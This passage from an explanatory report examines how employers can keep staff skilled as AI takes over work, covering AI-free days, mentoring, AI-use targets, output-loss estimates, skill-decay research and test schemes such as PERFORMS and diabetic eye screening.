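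These rules are hard to enforce. Allen Shoikhetbrod, Tully Rinckey's managing partner, pointed out that new lawyers arrive already used to ChatGPT and similar tools. His firm's entrance exercise relies on applicants' honesty, since anyone with 24 hours and a phone could get help. A firm that wanted stronger evidence could ask applicants to spend an hour working through a second case in person.

None of the three law firms reported measuring the effect of its rules. BCG says Shell has seen better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no figures and no comparison with juniors who used AI from the start.

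Deloitte's programme trains people both to do a task and to check an AI's attempt at it. For example, trainees reconcile a company's cash records with its bank statements, and also review a reconciliation produced by an AI tool. They spend most of the first year studying and take 12 of their 14 professional exams, but they also work in groups on a mock audit and have a work placement. They move on to real audits in the second year. ICAEW doesn't specify how many hours they spend on the traditional methods. Deloitte plans to monitor the first group, which started only in September, and adjust the programme.

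Carl Mayes, a vice president at the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, also wants juniors to do the work before they supervise AI doing it. In *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* (Runyon, 2026), Mayes describes a firm whose staff complete a series of simulated tax returns in a game-like tool before they see any automated ones. Mayes suggests using quiet periods for this training. Tax work is seasonal, so an accounting firm may find the time more easily than a hospital or a software company.

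Not every firm is protecting unassisted work. Law Gazette reports that Kennedys, an international law firm, is working with an AI company on a programme to prepare juniors for how their work is changing. Kennedys agrees that AI threatens the first drafts and document reviews that juniors have traditionally learned from. Its approach makes sense if its lawyers will seldom need to draft a contract from scratch, but it is riskier if they will have to recognize a badly drafted one.

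All these schemes are for people at the start of their careers. Published examples of firms regularly rotating experienced lawyers or auditors through posts without AI are hard to find. Deloitte's first year resembles such a post, but each trainee does it only once. The firms are therefore addressing never-skilling but not yet deskilling. A lawyer who spends three years drafting without AI could still lose the skill over the next thirty years of using it.

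A law firm could follow the example of the hospital that put AI in only half its rooms by handling some routine cases without AI and rotating its lawyers through them. It would have to choose cases in which the extra hours wouldn't harm the client, and decide who should pay for those hours.

### What a mentor adds

A deeper objection to AI-free days is that people don't maintain their skills alone. Fast Company Middle East's *We've lived through a skills apocalypse before* argues that AI-free Fridays and similar remedies fail to address the real problem, the loss of contact between apprentice and mentor. The column draws on the work of Matt Beane, who spent a decade studying how intelligent machines disrupt learning at work.

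Beane finds that valuable skills depend on challenge (work at the edge of the learner's ability), complexity (a view of the whole system around the task), and connection (a relationship of trust with someone who already has the skill). A machine can remove all three. In robotic surgery, for example, a senior surgeon at the controls can do an entire operation alone, so the trainee who used to learn by assisting now watches a screen.

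An AI-free day can make work challenging again, but it doesn't give a senior programmer any reason to sit down with a junior one. In Atlassian's experiment, teammates collaborated as much with AI as they did on a day without it. At Anthropic, about half of those interviewed said that collaboration hadn't changed. Others took many of their questions to Claude instead of to colleagues, and one senior engineer was sad that juniors came by less often. But the same engineer thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster, which suggests that losing some of that contact did little harm.

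The objection is strongest for trainees. An experienced programmer who spends Fridays fixing bugs without AI may keep that skill without a mentor, if tests or colleagues catch mistakes. A beginner who gets stuck on the same bug may stay stuck, or find a bad solution and remember it.

Putting trainees in AI-free posts with a mentor would answer much of the objection if the firm protected the mentor's time. Tully Rinckey's daily meetings are the clearest example, because the senior lawyer reviews the recruit's work and gives feedback. Trainees seem to want this. Smith (2026), in *KPMG rebuilds early careers training*, reports a survey of 906 American interns at the accounting firm KPMG, in which 57% said coaching from a person was the most valuable way they had learned and 3% chose AI-assisted learning. The survey didn't test what they had learned.

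But rotation doesn't restore the reason experts used to spend time with novices, which was that they needed the help. The surgeon needed the trainee's hands, and the partner needed the associate's draft. If an AI can produce a better draft in minutes, the mentor reads the trainee's version as a favour and may skip it in a busy week. The trainee may also get a self-contained exercise without seeing the rest of the case. A firm can reduce both problems by giving the trainee part of a live case, taking the trainee to client meetings and counting the mentor's hours as work when it decides on pay and promotion.

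Fast Company Middle East proposes a workplace version of the flight simulator. An AI could generate the cases and play a difficult client. The junior would do the work, and an expert would introduce problems and lead a discussion afterwards. KPMG has tried something similar with nearly 1,000 interns, some of whom investigated a staged fraud. Smith doubts that such exercises can reproduce the shock of having a partner find a mistake in a real client's file. Smith also considers KPMG's results promising but unproven, because most of the evidence comes from the firm itself.

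A software team could directly test whether mentors matter as much as Beane's work suggests. On its AI-free Fridays, it could pair a randomly chosen half of its juniors with senior colleagues and let the rest work alone. It could later compare how well the two groups repair unfamiliar faults without AI.

### AI-free days under AI-use targets

Employees may find it hard to work without AI if their employer tracks how often they use it. *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026) collects examples from early 2026. The consultancy Accenture began tracking senior employees' weekly logins to its AI tools and told them their use would be visible in promotion discussions. Amazon set an 80% weekly usage target for its AI coding tools, and the payments company Block required everyone to use generative AI daily. KPMG planned to grade AI use in its 2026 performance reviews, although 43% of its interns that summer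 named over-reliance as their main concern about AI.

Later in the year, some employers were also requiring staff to use a set number of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report in which Stanford management researcher Arvind Karunakaran warns that people who feel devalued by such rules eventually find mindless ways to satisfy them.

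Whether an AI-free day can survive depends on what the employer counts.

| What the employer counts | Effect of one AI-free day a week | Effect of a month in an AI-free post |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone used AI during the week | None, if they used it on another day | Four or more missed weeks |
| Whether someone used AI every day | One missed day a week | A month of missed days |
| Tokens or hours of use per week | Staff must use 25% more on each of the other four days | Nothing to count for the whole month |
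| A manager's judgement of how well someone uses AI | Depends on the manager | Depends on the manager |

Accenture's weekly logins are compatible with No AI Fridays, and so is Amazon's target if it counts people who use the tools at least once a week, but Block's rule is not. A token quota technically allows an AI-free Friday, but programmers who have to use Friday's tokens by Thursday may give AI tasks they would otherwise have done themselves. They could end the week with less unassisted practice than they had before the AI-free day was introduced.

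Staff who rotate into AI-free posts score badly on almost any of these measures. Someone who spent the spring in such a post would appear to have refused to adopt AI, just before the summer promotion round. A simple remedy is to leave scheduled unassisted time out of the calculation, so that someone who works four days with AI is judged on those four. The employer needs to put this in writing, because few people will risk a promotion on a manager's informal assurance.

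Junior staff most need to do the work themselves, but many feel pressure to use AI. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a report by an association of human resources professionals, 45% of entry-level and early-career staff reported this pressure, a higher share than in any other group. A firm like Barclay Damon can spare them this conflict by making the unassisted draft compulsory, since juniors don't have to justify following the firm's rule.

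By mid-2026, some employers had started discouraging AI use because of its cost. Bellamy's *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers* (2026) reports that all three companies were restricting AI use and that one company's bill had reached $15 million a month. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) also describes employers changing their incentives as costs rose. The organizer of No AI Fridays can now make a stronger case, because a day without AI saves tokens as well as helping to maintain skills.

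But if an employer limits AI use to save money, its staff won't necessarily get the practice they need. They will probably keep the AI for the hardest problems and do the easy ones by hand. They would then practise the skills they are least likely to lose, while the AI did the work that most needs an expert who can check it.

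## What practice without AI costs and how often it is needed

An employer considering a weekly AI-free day can estimate the lost output. Suppose someone produces 1 unit of work a day without AI and u units with it. If they work without AI for a share s of the time, their average daily output falls from u to (1 − s)u + s, a proportional loss of s(1 − 1/u).

If staff work without AI one day in five and AI doubles their output, they lose 0.2 × (1 − 1/2), or 10%, of what they would produce using AI every day. If AI raises output by 30%, the loss is 4.6%. The loss cannot exceed 20%, however good the AI becomes, because staff still use it on the other four days.

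### How much AI adds to programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) completed per engineer. The engineers reached it in the tenth month. Their output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they gained experience with it.

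After strict controls for other changes over the same months, AI accounted for an increase in output of about 50%. At that rate, one AI-free day a week would reduce weekly output by 6.7%. The company was keen on AI and did not limit its use, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

A pull request still needs more work before it becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that the effect of AI shrinks at each step towards a release. The table applies the formula to their estimates for developers who use every kind of AI coding tool.

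| What the employer counts | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without | Loss from one AI-free day a week | Loss from one AI-free day a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 4.6% | 1.1% |

Of these measures, releases are the closest to what customers receive, so 4.6% is probably the most useful figure for a weekly AI-free day. Demirer and colleagues say the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and launch the product. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Where review is the bottleneck, a day when programmers write less code and read more of it might delay releases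 very little.

Neither study randomly assigned AI to developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled three randomized trials covering 4,867 developers, in which an early code-completion tool raised the number of finished tasks by 26%. That implies a loss of 4.1%, but today's agents do much more of the work.

An employer can lose less output on an AI-free day by choosing work where AI adds little. In a study of one company by He and colleagues, AI barely raised output in older code, so the company would have lost little output by having that code repaired by hand.

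The 20% limit applies only if the employer sets aside a share of time. If staff must instead do one case in five by hand, the share of output lost grows as AI improves, because the unaided cases take up more of the week. Compared with using AI on every case, this rule reduces output by 17% if AI makes staff twice as fast and by 64% if it makes them ten times as fast. The quotas of unaided cases that Ong and colleagues propose for doctors could have this problem wherever AI saves a lot of time.

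Outages alone rarely justify weekly practice. If AI doubles output, each day of practice without it loses as much work as a skilled team could do by hand during a one-day outage. A team that practises 50 days a year would recover the lost work only if the AI were unavailable on 50 other days, even if an unpractised team got nothing done on those days. The main reasons to practise are therefore that skilled people catch mistakes and can do urgent work that can't wait for the AI to return.

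### The cost to patients and clients

When AI improves results for other people, such as patients, practice without it should be judged by its effect on them rather than on output. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the share of examinations in which trainees found polyps of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9% without AI to 39.5% with it. If AI caused the increase, trainees working without it would find such polyps in about 8 fewer patients per 100.

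A trainee who worked without AI on one list in five would find polyps in about 1.5 fewer patients per 100 overall. This estimate is imprecise because, after adjustment for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues' results are compatible with finding polyps in about 2 to 14 fewer patients per 100 examinations done without AI. Many of the missed polyps would never have become cancer, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would.

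The experienced doctors in the trial found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would apparently lose little if they practised without AI during routine colonoscopies. Trainees need this practice more, but it is riskier for their patients.

Staff can practise without AI on closed cases, whose outcomes are already known. Radiologists can reread old mammograms and lawyers can redraft old contracts without putting anyone at risk, and they can find out immediately whether they were right. But they don't practise gathering evidence, because someone else has already done it. An endoscopist watching a recording, for example, can practise spotting polyps but not deciding where to point the camera.

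Simulation restores some of that control and suits rare emergencies, but it requires equipment and people to write the cases.

For live work, the best compromise is usually to look first without AI, then check with AI before anyone acts on the decision. During a colonoscopy, if the equipment allows it, a supervisor could watch the AI's boxes on a separate screen and point out anything the trainee missed before the trainee leaves that part of the bowel.

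Working by hand first and then using AI protects the patient but can take longer than working without AI. Suppose a report takes an hour by hand and half an hour with AI. Writing it by hand adds half an hour, while writing it by hand and then again with AI adds a full hour. The extra time is much shorter if the AI only checks a finished answer, as with a mammogram.

### Which skills fade fastest

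In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how well people kept skills they didn't use. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss on the first day and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more. A loss that large would take an average performer down to roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. But only 2% of the results involved gaps of more than a year, and about half involved a week or less.

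Accuracy faded about three times as much as speed in that analysis, and *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the 2025 analysis of physical skills, also found that accuracy declines first. An employee who returns to unassisted work after a year may therefore seem competent because they are still quick, even though they make more mistakes. Tatel adds that people can trade one for the other, so an analyst might hide a loss of accuracy by slowing down.

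Older reviews found that people forget facts faster than they forget how to do things. An auditor may therefore remember how to trace a payment but forget which exceptions to look for. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support test two years after qualifying in those skills.

Most of this research concerns people who had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it completely. Experienced staff who work with AI have usually practised for years, and they still do parts of the job themselves. Their skills probably fade more slowly, but there is no good estimate of the rate for radiologists, programmers or analysts.

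### An illustrative practice schedule

How often someone needs to practise depends on how fast the skill fades. Suppose an unused skill loses 10% of its current level every six months. After t months, the share that remains is 0.9^(t/6), which reaches 95% when t = 6 × ln(0.95)/ln(0.9), or about 2.9 months. Someone who has to stay above 95% would therefore need to practise about every three months.

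The 10% figure is illustrative, and the calculation also assumes that one session fully restores the skill. The table shows how the result changes if either assumption changes. Its last two rows use the rates at which people lost newly learned physical skills in the 2025 analysis, and assume that skill declines by a constant proportion in each period.

| Loss without practice | Interval if a session restores everything | Interval if a session restores half of what was lost |
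|---|---|---|
| 10% in a year | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10% in six months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Half in 13 months (speed) | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Half in 6.5 months (accuracy) | 2 weeks | 1 week |

Answers to how often people need to practice without AI range from twice a year to once a week, so finding the right interval for a particular job requires measuring how fast its skills fade. If AI doubles output, working without it one day every three months reduces the year's output by about 0.8%, and one day every two weeks reduces it by about 5%.

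A job also involves many skills. A programmer who spends the spring session repairing a database isn't practising how to find a security flaw, so a quarterly schedule may leave each skill unpractised for a year or more. An employer could repeat only the few skills that matter most.

### Why fairly reliable AI may do the most damage

How fast people lose their skills also depends on whether they pay attention while the AI is on. James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor, professors at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, have built a mathematical model of this problem, which Shumsky and Taylor explain in the school's *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*.

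In the model, a worker receives the AI's output and either spends effort checking it or passes it on unchecked. The worker gets a bonus for good output but doesn't bear the full loss from a mistake, so the worker has less reason to check than the employer would like. Workers check an AI that is predictably bad because they expect errors, and they can safely skip checking one that is perfect. Between these extremes, the AI is right often enough that workers stop checking but still makes mistakes that matter.

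A more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a report takes $2 worth of an analyst's effort and catches every mistake. A missed mistake costs the analyst $20 in lost bonus and the firm $1,000. When the AI is wrong in 20% of reports, skipping the check costs the analyst $4 on average, so the analyst checks. When the AI improves and is wrong in only 5%, skipping the check costs $1 on average, so the analyst stops checking. The firm's average loss from mistakes then rises from zero to $50 a report.

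To get the analyst to check reports again, the firm would have to deduct $40 from the analyst's bonus for each mistake, or $200 if the AI's error rate fell to 1%. Checking costs more than it saves only when the AI is wrong in fewer than 0.2% of reports.

Workers who don't check the AI's work also lose the ability to do so over time. In the model, this happens slowly for simple tasks and faster for complex ones. Firms that do complex work often end up with either non-experts who mostly rely on the AI or experts who stay fully engaged. Making lost skills easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because workers expect to catch up later.

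Taylor doubts that better AI will remove the problem, because people will give it harder tasks. But the model assumes that workers respond to incentives in this way and doesn't show that they do. It also leaves out professional pride and the fear of harming a patient, which might keep many doctors checking even when their bonus gives them no reason to.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about reliability. In its model, employers decide how much of the work to give people, and people learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails. The two models are compatible, since an employer with a fairly reliable AI may have the most to gain from scheduling practice and the least reason to expect staff to practise on their own.

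The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a bleaker model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which reliance on AI erodes the knowledge a whole society shares. The remedy in the model is a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. A single employer could hardly adopt this, since it would give up accuracy while its competitors didn't.

### Feedback instead of switching the AI off

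If the problem is that people hand too much of their work to AI, an employer could try changing how they use it instead of taking it away. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-question test without AI.

Most participants had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request. After each problem, some saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Others earned points for a correct answer: 10 if they had used no AI or only hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

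The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half. The points had no significant effect on either, although people who could earn them used the assistant less overall. Employers who hope to solve the problem with a bonus may therefore find that it doesn't work.

| Group | Correct during practice | Correct on the test without AI |
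|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 64% |

People who received feedback did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, and they got more right during practice. In a job, feedback would preserve both the skill and the extra output, so it is a serious alternative to AI-free days.

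The evidence is still limited. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects of feedback could be close to zero. Having AI didn't significantly lower test scores, so there was little harm to prevent. The participants were also learning simple arithmetic in one sitting, not trying to keep a professional skill for years.

Feedback also requires an AI that can give partial help. A chatbot can give a programmer a hint, but a tool that draws boxes around polyps can't do the same for an endoscopist. Because the AI stays on, an employer would still need an occasional AI-off test to see whether the feedback was working.

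### Why practice gets postponed

A 10% loss averaged over a year can feel much larger in the week before a deadline. Managers will cancel an AI-free Friday that falls on the day of a release, and a team that releases every two weeks may never hold one. A quarterly requirement is easier to meet because the team can choose a quiet week. In the illustrative model, waiting four months instead of three lowers skill from 95% to 93%, so a short delay does little harm if the session still takes place.

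Staff shortages are harder to work around. The people who most need to recognize the AI's mistakes often have the most AI output to check, like the reviewers whose load doubled. If their employer adds unassisted practice without reducing their other work, they will probably rush both the practice and the reviews.

People may also secretly use AI during work they are supposed to do without it. Maier and colleagues cite research in which learners got around limits on what an assistant would tell them.

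People who rely on AI instead of practicing without it may have good reasons. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that people who take time to master their material risk falling behind those who use AI to produce more, and that many promotions depend on early output. *When AI agents are too smart for our own good*, from Smith School of Business, describes the same pressure on people who would rather understand their work deeply.

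The benefits of practice also take time to appear. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains from AI hid a gradual dulling of judgement, which they call "intuition rust". According to UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), the company whose accountants forgot routine tasks after years with automated software noticed the loss only when a client found errors in reports the accountants had prepared by hand. It then had to pay the software provider to correct them.

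Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that most of today's gains from AI come from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. If so, a firm that neglects training could see no harm until those experts retire, which could take decades.

By then, the people it did train may be working for someone else. Singh and colleagues model two identical firms whose workers can move between them. In one example, the firm that builds its workers' skills earns 7.47 per worker, while the firm that builds none and benefits from the other's efforts earns 7.73. But workers may prefer an employer that keeps them skilled, particularly where firms can't compete on pay. In the model, this preference can shift practice away from the least skilled workers and towards the best ones, whom firms most want to attract.

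A profession could reduce this problem by requiring every employer to provide the same minimum practice, much as aviation requires pilots to have made recent take-offs and landings. No firm would then gain an advantage by skipping practice, though a badly chosen minimum would waste time at every firm.

### When to let a skill go

The strongest case against practice is that some skills are no longer worth the time it takes to keep them. Margondai and colleagues note that Plato objected to writing because people would stop using their memories, yet few people now think literacy was a mistake. Staff who practice an obsolete skill could spend that time serving someone or learning something more useful.

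This argument is convincing when the AI does the task better than the person would, another supplier can replace it quickly, and there is some other way to catch its mistakes. If two AI services are each unavailable for 1% of a 2,000-hour working year, or 20 hours, and they fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 12 minutes a year, and few employers would pay for regular practice to cover that.

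A second AI service may fail at the same time as the first, because two suppliers can depend on the same data centre and one network failure can cut an office off from both. A second AI is also not a safe check on the first. Better checks include a test that shows whether a program works, a bank statement that has to match the accounts, and a laboratory result.

The table applies the three conditions to some skills from the earlier cases and a few others. The decisions are judgements, and a better AI or a new way of checking it could change them.

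| Skill | Does AI do it better? | Can another supplier step in? | Is there another check? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a programming language's exact commands | Yes | Yes | Yes, a wrong command usually fails at once | Let it go |
| Matching payments to a bank statement | Yes | Yes | Yes, the totals must agree | Let most staff lose it |
| Finding the cause of a fault in a live payment system | Often | Not if the fault blocks access | Partly, through tests | Keep it in a small team |
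| Diagnosing a rare disease | Often | Yes | Sometimes, through a laboratory test | Keep it among specialists |
| Spotting polyps during a colonoscopy | For trainees, but perhaps not for experienced doctors | Rarely in the middle of an examination | Not until a later examination | Keep it |
| Judging whether a report answers the right question | Sometimes | Yes | No | Keep it |

The skills that remain are mostly those for defining the problem, recognizing a wrong answer that nothing else would catch, and acting when there is no time to find a replacement. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* hints that the second may be scarce. In the last round of this small pilot study, which had no comparison group, 74% of participants used AI for difficult problems. On average, they were more confident that its answers were correct than that they could prove them correct.

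Not everyone has to keep every surviving skill. If AI doubles output and four members of a 20-person department work without it one day a week, the department loses 2% of its output, compared with 10% if all 20 did so. Those four could handle emergencies and re-analyse a sample of the AI's work. The department would also have to keep adding junior staff to the group, since the experienced members will eventually leave.

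## How to measure whether skill is preserved

A department that pays people to stay in practice needs to know whether they can still do the work without AI. A single score isn't enough, because people can keep some of the skills a job requires while losing others. Most of the figures that employers already collect don't measure unaided skill.

### Four things to measure

| What to measure | How to measure it | What the result can't show |
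|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | People work on cases with known answers, without AI | Whether they check the AI when they have it |
| Unaided speed | Someone times them on the same cases | Whether they rushed |
| Noticing AI errors | People review AI advice that contains some planted mistakes | Whether they could do the work from scratch |
| Finishing a whole case as a team | A team takes a case from raw material to decision with every AI tool off | Which member needs more practice |

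Measuring accuracy requires both sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases a person flags, and specificity, the share of normal cases the person does not flag. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because someone who flags every case would score 100%.

Organizations can easily overlook measuring the skill of a team as a whole. Every member of an insurer's flood team may be able to value a damaged kitchen, but if AI has sorted the claims and ordered the surveys for two years, the team may not know how to start without it. The insurer could give the team ten old claims to handle without AI and count how many it settles correctly in a day.

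Satisfaction surveys record how people feel about their work. They don't measure skill, and people's confidence is a poor guide to how skilled they are.

AI-assisted output doesn't measure people's analytic skills, because it mixes them with the tool's. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a school mathematics experiment in which access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised pupils' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. In another experiment, patent lawyers used AI for three months and produced better drafts with it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers outperformed the control group. The juniors did no better than the control group on average, but more of them did well and more did badly, so an employer should look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

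An outage can provide a rough measurement without a planned drill. The paper also cites a study of a call centre where the AI assistant sometimes failed. During the failures, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it. They may have learned from its suggestions, but they also had more experience by then, and speed alone doesn't show that their answers were right.

### PERFORMS: test sets for breast-screening readers

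A test set is a fixed collection of cases with known answers. It can measure accuracy much sooner than ordinary work can, because it can include plenty of rare cases. In rich countries, for example, about 8 to 15 women in every thousand screened have breast cancer. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training for screening readers, says that an audit of ordinary work can take several years to show whether a reader meets national standards, and years more to show whether training has helped.

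Every breast-screening reader in the UK has to take part in a testing scheme called PERFORMS. The scheme releases sets of 60 cases twice a year, which include difficult cancers as well as normal and benign cases (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Readers receive their results to help them improve (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018, *The relationship between breast screening readers’ real-life performance and their associated performance*).

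The scores are related to performance at work. In *The Relationship between Mammography Readers’ Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, Chen, James and colleagues (2020) studied 452 readers in England and found that those with unusually poor test results detected 7.2 cancers per thousand women at work, compared with 7.9 for other readers. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a small difference between group averages, so a manager can't conclude from one bad score that a particular reader is missing cancers.

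The test can also distinguish beginners from experienced readers. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) compared 59 newcomers with 726 experienced readers on the same difficult cases. The newcomers found 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers found 86%. If a generation of trainees failed to learn because AI did the searching, a test like this would probably show it.

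A test can show whether skill is preserved only if a change in someone's score reflects a change in their work. The evidence for this is more limited. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers over the period around the year they first took a test set. Those with higher sensitivity on the test tended to improve more at work, with a correlation of 0.69. But those who wrongly flagged more normal cases also tended to improve more. Some may have started to recall more women, which finds more cancers without any improvement in skill.

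Test sets can train readers as well as measure their skill. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases to help readers recognize features that don't need a recall. The recall rate fell significantly among the 317 readers who took the ordinary tests before and after it. However, these readers had volunteered, and a difference in the cases could also have affected the result.

The same cases can be used to score an AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI on 600 cases from ten PERFORMS sets that people had read between 2012 and 2023. A hospital with both scores can measure how far its readers are behind or ahead of the AI.

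### Monthly tests for eye-screening graders

England's diabetic eye screening programme tests its staff more often. Its graders examine photographs of the retina for damage that could threaten sight. Under the current rules in Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening*, they should complete at least ten monthly sets of 20 images a year. The programme doesn't rely on results from fewer than six sets. A grader returning from long leave should take the current test before starting work again. An employer could apply the same rule to anyone moving from AI-assisted work to an unassisted post.

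*The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015) explains how the programme sets the answers. The programme invites some of its highest-scoring graders to join a panel, shows each image to three panel members and uses only images on which all three agree. If many test-takers later dispute an answer, the programme reviews it.

Graders get a green flag if they find more than 85% of the cases that need referral. At 85% or below, the flag is amber and the supervisor considers extra training. At 80% or below, it is red, and the grader must stop unsupervised work and retrain. Public Health England's *Recovery Test Sets for Red Flagged Graders* (2016) allows these graders up to five further tests over six months. They can't review the images after a test, which keeps the answers secret.

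These thresholds are better at protecting patients than at detecting a loss of skill. A grader who falls from 98% to 87% still has a green flag. Taylor and Widdowson therefore tell supervisors to act when a grader's results decline, even if they remain above the threshold. An employer worried that AI is eroding skills should likewise compare people with their own earlier scores.

The programme acknowledges that a test score doesn't measure everyday grading. Graders may work differently to get a high score, and some do badly because they dislike tests or are short of time. Supervisors therefore also have a second person grade at least 10% of the images that each grader calls normal, and they compare each grader's decisions with the final ones. Most graders must also assess images from at least 1,000 patients a year to maintain their expertise. This combination of minimum practice, regular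 tests and checks on real work is a good model for an employer that uses AI.

Such a test can reveal large differences between graders, as it did in Scotland's separate programme. *External quality assurance for image grading* (Goatman, Philip and colleagues, 2012) reports two rounds, in 2008 and 2010, that used the same 100 images. The 84 graders in the second round typically took three and a half hours. Individual graders in that round found between 62.5% and 100% of the cases that needed referral.

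After the first round, senior graders discussed the results and issued guidance. One centre found 72% of the cases needing referral in 2008 and 91% in 2010. Feedback may have caused the improvement, but the graders were also seeing the images for a second time, and the national median stayed at 92.5%.

Goatman and colleagues left out ten images on which the most senior graders couldn't reach a two-thirds majority, arguing that a test has to separate clear mistakes from unavoidable uncertainty. Leaving them out makes the score fairer, but the test then doesn't measure judgement in borderline cases, where an organization may most want an experienced person.

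The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) examines the possibility that AI will eventually do some of this grading. English graders have had to take at least ten tests a year since April 2014. If the programme adopts AI, it can compare their later unaided scores with years of earlier ones, which few other employers could do.

### Practice records and contests without AI

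Programming contests offer a different kind of evidence, because some ban AI and competitors leave detailed records of how they practised. *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising and competing, from 2018 to 2025. It links 2,480 of them to the ICPC, a contest for university students, or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. Both hold supervised finals where competitors can't use their own devices or get outside help.

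Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so the study infers it from three habits. People who rely on AI should solve more problems on the first attempt, make fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries after a failure. The study combines these habits into a single score for how closely a person's practice fits this pattern.

Among users with no link to the two contests, those with more AI-like practice improved less. Users who scored one standard deviation higher on AI-like practice tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. Users linked to the contests showed no clear relationship between the score and improvement.

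In the ICPC finals, by contrast, competitors whose practice had shifted towards AI did better, but only if they had started in the AI era. The estimated advantage is small, about 0.16 more problems solved against an average of 4.8. The estimate is based on 80 results from 67 people, and each result is a three-person team's score.

The qualifying rounds may have eliminated people who let AI do their practice for them, which would explain both findings, but the study can't confirm this. Practice habits were already changing before the AI tools arrived, and one of the differences between older and newer users was largest on problems that AI handled badly, so some of what looks like AI use may be something else.

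The rating comparison is also subject to selection bias because it includes only people who stayed active after ChatGPT appeared, which excludes 43% of the contest-linked users and 34% of the others. Under the study's loosest definition of "active", more AI-like practice was associated with significantly smaller gains among contest-linked users too. The apparent difference between the groups may therefore depend partly on who kept practising.

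Codeforces ratings measure people against one another, so they wouldn't change if everyone got worse at the same rate. A firm that ranks its analysts each year could likewise miss a general decline, so employers should use a fixed test set, which would reveal it.

### How many cases it takes

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂, they need roughly this many cases in each period:

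n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% significance level. To detect a fall like the one in adenoma detection in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives about 820 unassisted examinations in each period (7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036). The Polish study had 795 in the first period and 648 in the second.

| Change to detect | Cases needed in each period |
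|---|---|
| Share of abnormal test cases found falls from 95% to 85% | 140 abnormal cases |
| Detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% | 820 examinations |
| Detection rate falls from 35% to 30% | 1,370 examinations |
| Cancers found fall from 8 to 6 per thousand women | 27,000 women |
| Cancers found fall from 7.9 to 7.2 per thousand women | 240,000 women |

The last row is the difference between the two groups of PERFORMS readers. A reader who saw 5,000 women a year would need 48 years of data in each period to show that their detection rate had fallen by that much.

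Even for more common findings, monitoring one person rarely works. Suppose a doctor's true detection rate falls from 35% to 30% after AI arrives. A standard test comparing 100 unassisted examinations from before with 100 from after would detect the fall about one time in eight. Detecting it reliably would require 1,370 examinations in each period. At the Polish doctors' pace of about 34 unassisted examinations in three months, one doctor would need ten years to complete enough for a single period.

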